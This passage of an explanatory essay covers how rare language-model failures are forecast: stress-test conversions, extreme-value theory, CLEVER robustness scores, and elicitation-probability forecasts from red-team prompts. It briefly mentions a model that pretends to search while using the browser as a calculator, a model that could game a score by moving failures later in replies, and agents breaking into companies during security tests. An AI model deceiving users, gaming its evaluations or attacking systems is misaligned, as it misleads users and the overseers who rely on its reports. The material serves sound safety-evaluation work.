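The factor is fairly steady for graphic violence, but for hate it fell to about an eighth of its original value over two releases. For violent wrongdoing, the failure rate on difficult prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, while the rate in traffic fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 responses. Some of the variation is chance, since a few of the traffic rates come from fewer than 20 cases.

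Williams and colleagues used a more flexible conversion than a constant factor. For each of nine categories, they fitted a straight line between the logarithms of the two rates for the three earlier models, then used it to predict the rate for GPT-5.4. Seven predictions were within a factor of about two. The prediction for non-violent wrongdoing was 16 times too low, and the one for extremism was more than 30 times too low. In both cases GPT-5.4 had no failures on the difficult prompts, so the stress test provided little data for a prediction. Each line also had two parameters fitted to only three models, which is a weak basis for any prediction.

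Their preferred method, which needs no conversion, is to take real conversations with the previous model, have the new model write the next response, and count the failures. For GPT-5.4, this was more accurate than the converted stress tests in six of the nine categories. However, assuming that nothing would change was at least as accurate as this method in nine of the 20 categories they tracked. The method's worst prediction, for the model's habit of using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, was 21 times too low. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live service, some of which they have since corrected.

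Replaying conversations cannot reveal failures that are too rare for the sample. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

### The largest of many draws

Extreme-value theory offers a way to go beyond the sample. In the earlier derivation of the Weibull curve, a chain failed at its weakest link, so the smallest of many values mattered. The same mathematics covers the largest. Take the largest of n independent draws from one distribution, and shift and rescale it as n grows. If it settles down to a stable distribution at all, that distribution has one of three forms:

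- A Gumbel distribution, for draws whose extremes thin out quickly, such as those from a bell curve.
- A Fréchet distribution, for draws with a heavy tail, in which a value ten times as large is rarer only by some fixed factor.
- A reversed Weibull distribution, for many kinds of draws that cannot exceed some upper limit u. The chance that the largest is at most x is then exp(-((u - x)/s)^k), which is the Weibull survival curve measured downwards from u.

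An analyst can therefore fit a simple curve to the extremes without knowing the whole distribution. However, *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains that only the most extreme observations are relevant, and they may be a small fraction of the data.

### CLEVER and the steps it missed

An early use in machine learning was CLEVER, an estimate of how much an image has to change before a classifier mislabels it. Suppose the classifier scores the correct label 2 points higher than a wrong one. If that margin can shrink by at most 4 points per unit of change in the image, no change smaller than 2/4 = 0.5 can produce that wrong label.

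The maximum rate, 4 in this example, is hard to find. The algorithm in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) picks random points around the image in batches, calculates how steeply the margin changes at each point (its gradient), and keeps the largest value from each batch. It fits a reversed Weibull distribution to these values and uses the fitted upper limit, u, as the maximum rate. The score is the margin divided by u, capped at the radius of the region searched.

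Ian Goodfellow, a machine-learning researcher, soon showed that the score could greatly overestimate robustness. If a classifier first rounds the brightness of each pixel to a whole number, its output is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. Random points nearly always land on the flat parts, where the gradient is zero, so the score is as high as it can be even though an attacker can still cross a jump with a small change.

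Weng, Zhang and colleagues responded in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) by replacing such rounding with a smooth approximation when calculating gradients. They demonstrated this on a large image classifier and also derived a second version of the score that accounts for curvature. The approximation helps when the evaluator knows where the steps are, but not when sampling misses a steep region. If the region fills a billionth of the space searched, a million random points have a 0.1% chance of hitting it. If they all miss, the fitted limit will reflect only the gentler surroundings. Researchers who need a guarantee now use verification methods that calculate a provable bound instead of estimating one from samples.

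### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied extreme-value theory to language models. A single answer to a prompt is either harmful or not, but the probability of a harmful answer is a number that testers can measure even when it is tiny. Jones and colleagues call it the elicitation probability, here written r. They convert it to a score,

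ψ = -ln(-ln r),

which rises as r rises. They then assume that among the riskiest prompts, the share S(ψ) scoring above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln S(ψ) = c - dψ.

This is the tail of a Gumbel distribution. It is also a survival curve with a constant hazard rate, where the score takes the place of time. Jones and colleagues fit c and d to the ten highest scores in the test. Under this fit, one prompt in n scores above (c + ln n)/d.

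On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies -ln r by the same fraction. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an r of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has an r of one in 10,000. Then -ln r falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Another fall of a third gives 6.1 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000, which is an r of about 1 in 460. For the riskiest in 100,000, the forecast r is about 1 in 60. A test in which every answer was harmless can therefore lead to a forecast of regular failures.

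Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, meant to extract information about making or handling the substance. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest r among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Very large errors in a minority of forecasts raised the average, since 72% were within a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell-curve method.

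They did better at forecasting what share of prompts would exceed a set level of risk, and were off by a factor of 6 or 7 on average. They also tested the method on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, where their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. That average is low partly because it includes questions on which the test had already revealed the problem. On the other questions, the error was 0.14.

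In most of these experiments, r was the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which software can calculate directly. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers and looked for the keyword anywhere in them. The forecasts remained fairly accurate and correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest r would exceed one half.

### When the forecast is too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes three ways the forecast can go wrong. Even if the tail is exactly straight, ten scores give only a rough estimate of its slope. If the true tail curves, the forecast can be too high or too low. The most dangerous case is when the test lacks a rare kind of input.

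In one constructed example, a model has to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts come from a much stronger kind of attack. A random test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of the stronger attacks, but a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, the line fitted to its results describes only the weaker attacks. Extrapolating from that line is the same mistake as extrapolating from a batch of hardware in which only the defective units have failed so far, except that here the test misses the dangerous group instead of the durable one.

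Forecasts for real prompts were also inaccurate. Schwarzer and Niekum used user messages marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. Their forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose for its large error, a line fitted to 250 prompts underestimated the probability for the riskiest of 2,050 others by a factor of about 60. The line was extrapolated to less than ten times as many prompts as it was fitted to.

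Their remedy is to fine-tune the model so that its highest scores lie closer to the line, which reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. The score covers only the first word of a reply, so a model could in principle achieve this by moving its failures later in the reply. To check for this, they sampled 8,064 longer replies. The original model gave away the password in 388 of them, and the retrained model in none. The new cases they tested were all of the kinds used in training, so the result doesn't show that a forecast would stay accurate for a new kind of attack.

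### Approaching the rare event in stages

Another method generates rare failures instead of extrapolating to them. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) draw random prompts, keep the fraction that produce the worst behaviour, make variations on those, and repeat. They multiply the fractions to estimate the probability of failure. If they kept a tenth of the prompts three times, and a fifth of the last group crossed the failure threshold, the estimate would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.0002.

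Eshra and colleagues applied this method to twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 evaluations. The failures were mostly expensive rather than dangerous, such as endlessly long or repetitive answers. The starting prompts were random strings of tokens, which few users would type, and the failure probabilities changed considerably with how they generated these prompts. They therefore present the results as a basis for comparing models, not as estimates of failure rates in service.

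Schwarzer and Niekum also object to such methods because deliberately causing many severe failures may itself be dangerous. Agents have broken into real companies during security tests, which is a good reason to take this objection seriously. Extrapolation has the advantage that the test need not contain any actual failures.

### From thousands of prompts to billions

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on up to 1,000 times as many held-out prompts as they had used in the test, but their largest deployments, of up to 500,000 prompts, reused the same 100,000 prompts. Williams and colleagues checked their forecasts against real traffic, but for behaviour that mostly occurred at least once in 100,000 responses. Both checks were far smaller than a service with billions of requests. Nobody has validated a general way to convert failure rates under attack into failure rates in ordinary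 use.

Jones and colleagues expect their method to extend smoothly to such a service, because each tenfold increase in the number of prompts extends the line by only one more step. This extrapolation is reliable only if no new kind of prompt becomes important at the larger scale. A kind that makes up one in a million prompts has about a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of 100,000, yet would appear about 1,000 times in a billion. Arrhenius extrapolations also go far beyond the data, but engineers can support them with knowledge of the reaction, whereas the straight line for language models is mainly an observed pattern.

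A developer can still test the line after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live use and updating the forecast as requests arrive. The developer could use the first million requests to predict the highest probability in the next ten million, then check that prediction before relying on a longer forecast. This would work for failures that are tolerable in small numbers, but not for one that must never happen.
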